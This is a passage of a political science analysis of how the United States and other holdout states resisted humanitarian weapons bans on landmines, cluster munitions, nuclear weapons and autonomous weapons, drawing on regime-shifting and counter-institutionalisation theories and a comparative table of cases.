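Most of what the holdouts did falls outside the definition because it didn't involve more than one institution. The United States bargained over exceptions within the landmine talks, as its allies did over Article 21 within the cluster munition talks. Démarches are messages from one government to another, and a Pentagon memorandum involves only the US government. In 2026 the United States and Russia weakened the text on autonomous weapons inside the CCW.

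The American decision in January 1997 to pursue a landmine ban in the Conference on Disarmament resembles regime shifting, although the Ottawa Process had not yet produced any rules to challenge. The cluster munition protocol proposed in 2011 is a much clearer case, because the Convention on Cluster Munitions was already in force and the United States and its partners were using the CCW to promote rules that conflicted with it. "Shifting" is a slightly awkward word for this, since the United States had never left the CCW, and the attempt failed.

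The 2011 challenge failed because Norway, Austria and Mexico belonged to both treaties and could veto it in the forum that the challengers had chosen. Morse and Keohane's scheme does not anticipate this, because it places the veto players in the institution under challenge. A consensus forum is a poor place to attack another treaty if that treaty's supporters are also members.

The American Political Declaration on military AI of 2023 resembles another of Morse and Keohane's cases, the Proliferation Security Initiative. The United States started this informal network with ten partners in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Under the law of the sea, a navy generally needs the consent of the country where a ship is registered before boarding it. The partners left that rule in place and signed agreements with registering countries to make consent easier to get. The initiative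 modified how states applied an existing rule. The Declaration had no treaty rule on autonomous weapons to modify, so it was at most an attempt to forestall one. The initiative also survived a change of president and had more than 100 participants by 2012, whereas the Declaration's meetings stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

Evidence from other fields may also make regime shifting look easier for powerful states than it is in disarmament. In the trade talks, developing countries had to accept the patent rules or lose the tariff reductions. The United States had no comparable benefit to attach to the cluster munition protocol. Joining an energy agency, unlike joining a weapons ban, also does not require a state to give up weapons. The United States resisted the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which 75 states founded in 2009, but had signed up by January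 2013.

### Zürn's account of counter-institutionalisation

The political scientist Michael Zürn uses the term counter-institutionalisation for practices that use some international institutions to weaken or challenge others. Pegram (2019) quotes this definition in a review of Zürn's book *A Theory of Global Governance*. The term covers almost the same conduct as contested multilateralism, but Zürn explains that conduct differently.

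Morse and Keohane trace most dissatisfaction to events outside the institution, such as a new activist campaign or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zürn (2018) argues in *Contested Global Governance* that the system itself produces the challenges. International institutions became much more intrusive in the 1990s, but they justified their decisions with technical expertise and gave powerful states privileges. As a result, more governments and citizens came to see them as illegitimate.

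According to Zürn's chapter *Counter-Institutionalization in the Global Governance System*, challengers also differ in their methods and aims. Established Western powers build and use parallel forums, especially when the dominant institution gives each state one vote. Rising powers use other institutions to gain more influence over the existing ones, which they regard as biased towards the West.

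This describes the American preference for older forums fairly well. The landmine conference and the General Assembly both gave each participating state one vote. The United States lost at the conference and boycotted the negotiations that the Assembly convened. The NPT fits best, because it treats its five nuclear-armed members differently from everyone else. The CCW fits less well, since every member has the same veto.

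Neither of Zürn's categories covers the states that led the bans. Norway, Ireland and Canada are Western but had no special privileges to protect, and Mozambique was not a rising power. The cases support both accounts of the causes. The consensus rule, a feature of the CCW itself, repeatedly caused frustration, while campaigners and the use of cluster munitions in Lebanon help explain why governments acted when they did.

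The United States also acts differently on weapons than on trade. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) argues that, to win the support of more states, the United States admitted them to the institutions it had built, lost control as a result, and turned to smaller clubs. On cluster munitions and autonomous weapons it has preferred the CCW, which has 128 parties, including Russia and China. Because the CCW works by consensus, a state can admit everyone and still block decisions. This removes much of the dilemma for a state that mainly wants to prevent decisions, but not for one that wants a new agreement.

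Timing does not explain why the United States refused a voluntary text in A Coruña in February 2026, but another of Zürn's distinctions helps. *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority* (Zürn, 2020) distinguishes reformist challengers, who object to how an institution uses its authority, from revisionist challengers, who object to its having authority at all. The United States was reformist in 2011, when it offered to accept binding limits on cluster munitions in a different forum. Its rejection of global governance of AI in 2026 was closer to revisionist, and a government that holds that view may refuse even a weak voluntary text.

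### The cases side by side

The table lists each move by a holdout, so some weapons appear more than once. The last column gives the condition that seems to best explain each result.

| Case | Holdout's move | Timing | What it obtained | What it failed to obtain | Condition that seems to explain the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmines, 1997 | The United States asked for exceptions inside the talks | At the final conference | Somewhat stronger verification, which Germany had pressed harder for | Exceptions for Korea and mixed mines, and a long deferral | A two-thirds rule among states already committed to a ban |
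| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The United States stayed away and lobbied allies that took part | Before the text was final | A clause on joint operations | Removal of the paragraphs on transfer and assistance | Allies wanted legal protection for their own soldiers |
| Cluster munition protocol, 2011 | The United States and others promoted a rival instrument | After the ban was in force | No part of the protocol | Other states' approval for keeping newer munitions | Opponents had a veto and already had a stronger treaty |
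| National policies, from 1996 | The United States limited its own weapons | Before and after the treaties | Freedom to reverse the limits | An end to demands that it join | No other state had to agree |
| Nuclear ban, 2016–2017 | The United States asked allies to vote no and stay away | Before the talks began | The absence of nearly all its NATO allies | A halt to the treaty, and any clause on joint operations | Allies relied on the banned weapon for their defence |
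| Nuclear ban, 2020 | The United States asked members to withdraw | Just before entry into force | Nothing | Any withdrawal | Most members had no American nuclear protection to lose |
| Military AI, 2023 | The United States offered a voluntary declaration | Before any treaty negotiations | Endorsement by more than 50 states | An end to calls for a treaty | Endorsing cost little and did not rule out a treaty |
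| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | The United States and Russia sought weaker terms in the CCW | Before any breakaway process | Two more years of talks with no promise of binding rules | For the United States, a five-year mandate for optional guidelines | A consensus rule, and no other negotiations under way |

The holdouts generally did better when they acted early, but they also tended to ask for less then. On the nuclear ban, the United States asked allies in 2016 to keep an existing policy, while in its 2020 letter it asked governments to reverse one. The size of the request, rather than the timing, may therefore explain the better results.

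Morse and Keohane's point about credibility is another reason acting early helps. The United States accepted CCW talks on cluster munitions only after a separate process had begun. In November 2026, nobody had offered to host separate talks on autonomous weapons, so the threat to leave the CCW was easier to discount. Russia might have refused a stronger mandate anyway.

### Testing four explanations

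The autonomous weapons talks fit the explanation based on voting rules. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the CCW's members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, despite wide support for them. Løvold quoted a statement in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

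Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not fit this pattern. The conference could have adopted the text by a two-thirds majority, and the allies that wanted a clause on joint operations did not have enough supporters to win a vote, but they still got the clause. A majority may make concessions to states whose votes it does not need if it wants them to join the treaty, as the Irish hosts wanted Britain to.

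The consensus rule also favours any state that would rather have no agreement than the one on offer, and that state is not always a military power. On cluster munitions, the United States was in that position in 2006 and Norway was in 2011.

Allies' decisions to join a ban seem to depend more on whether they rely on the banned weapon itself than on whether they rely on the holdout for their defence. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, but Washington expected most of its NATO allies to sign the cluster munition ban, even though they relied on the United States for their defence. Norway could give up cluster munitions and still expect American help in a war, but joining the nuclear ban would mean rejecting part of the help it expected.

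Sweden complicates this, because it stayed out of the nuclear ban even though it had no American nuclear guarantee to lose. A state's general dependence on a great power can evidently matter too, at least when the great power opposing the ban emphasizes it.

Governments' responses match the weapon's military value in only some cases. The governments that have nuclear weapons consider them essential, and none has joined the ban. But successive American presidents have stayed outside the landmine treaty even though American forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and Britain agreed to give up cluster bombs that its forces still had in service.

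Mines may have been valuable to the Pentagon for a war in Korea, even if it never fought one, but counting that kind of value makes the explanation hard to test. If the only evidence of a weapon's value is that a government refuses to give it up, the value cannot also explain the refusal. Independent evidence would have to come from war plans, spending or use in combat, and for American mines those sources conflict.

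Article 21 of the cluster munition ban fits the idea that states get more by asking for one exception than by opposing the whole treaty. America's allies, including Britain, accepted most of the ban, asked for protection in joint operations and got it. But the same conference refused Britain's hosting clause, which was also a single request. Because the conference, the weapon and the country were the same, the number of requests cannot explain the different results.

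The content of the requests might explain why some succeeded and others failed. Article 21 protected soldiers from prosecution for serving beside an ally, while the hosting clause would have left the banned weapon in place on a member's territory. The landmine conference refused exceptions for Korea and for mixed mines, which would also have left the weapon in place. The cluster munition ban provides at least one counterexample, since it leaves out a narrow group of shells such as the German SMArt 155. Supporters of the ban could argue that these shells did not cause the harm it was meant to stop, an argument nobody could make for ordinary antipersonnel mines in Korea.

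None of the four explanations is sufficient alone. Voting rules and allies' dependence explain more of the cases in the table when each is stated more narrowly. A holdout does well in a consensus forum if it can accept having no agreement and its opponents cannot negotiate elsewhere. Outside such a forum, it does well when its allies need the banned weapon or want the same concession for their own reasons. Military value matters partly because allies are more likely to rely on a weapon that the holdout considers essential.

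A weakness of this combined account is that it was built from the same cases it explains. A breakaway process on autonomous weapons would be a better test. If the account is right, American allies that do not expect to rely on such weapons should be fairly willing to join a ban, especially one with a clause on joint operations. Poland and the Baltic states, which want every means of defence against Russia, should mostly stay out. If nearly all the allies stayed out, that would suggest general dependence on the United States matters more than the cases up to 2026 indicate.

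### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table's eight rows cover only four subjects, and the United States is involved in every row. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Norway had the landmine ban as a model when it started the Oslo Process, and the United States, after losing in a conference it had joined late, stayed away from the next one. The eight cases therefore support weaker conclusions than eight independent cases would.

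The explanations also overlap in the nuclear case. Nuclear weapons have the highest military value, American allies depend on them, and the United States opposed the whole treaty. All three predict that a NATO member would refuse to join, so the refusals do not show which matters most. A better test would be a ban on a weapon that a holdout values highly but its allies do not need.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison, because three of the four subjects led to a treaty without the main powers. If a holdout persuaded other governments to drop an idea before anyone proposed a conference, that success would probably leave little public record and would not appear in the table. Holdouts may therefore be more effective than the comparison suggests.

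There is also much more evidence about American conduct than about anyone else's. It includes leaked cables and the 2016 paper to NATO allies, and Congress and the Pentagon publish a great deal. No comparable collection of Russian or Chinese instructions to embassies is available. Evidence about Russia comes mostly from its public statements and from observers of the talks, such as Løvold, who supports a treaty. The record on China is thinner still. It includes votes, abstentions and refusals to endorse texts, but very little about what Chinese diplomats told other governments in private.

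Some of the imbalance may be real, because the United States had far more allies inside these negotiations than Russia or China did, and so had more governments to lobby and more joint operations to protect. But Russia could have privately pressured Kazakhstan, for example, or China a government that owed it money, without leaving a public record. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about how the United States responds to bans, and only weak evidence about great powers in general.
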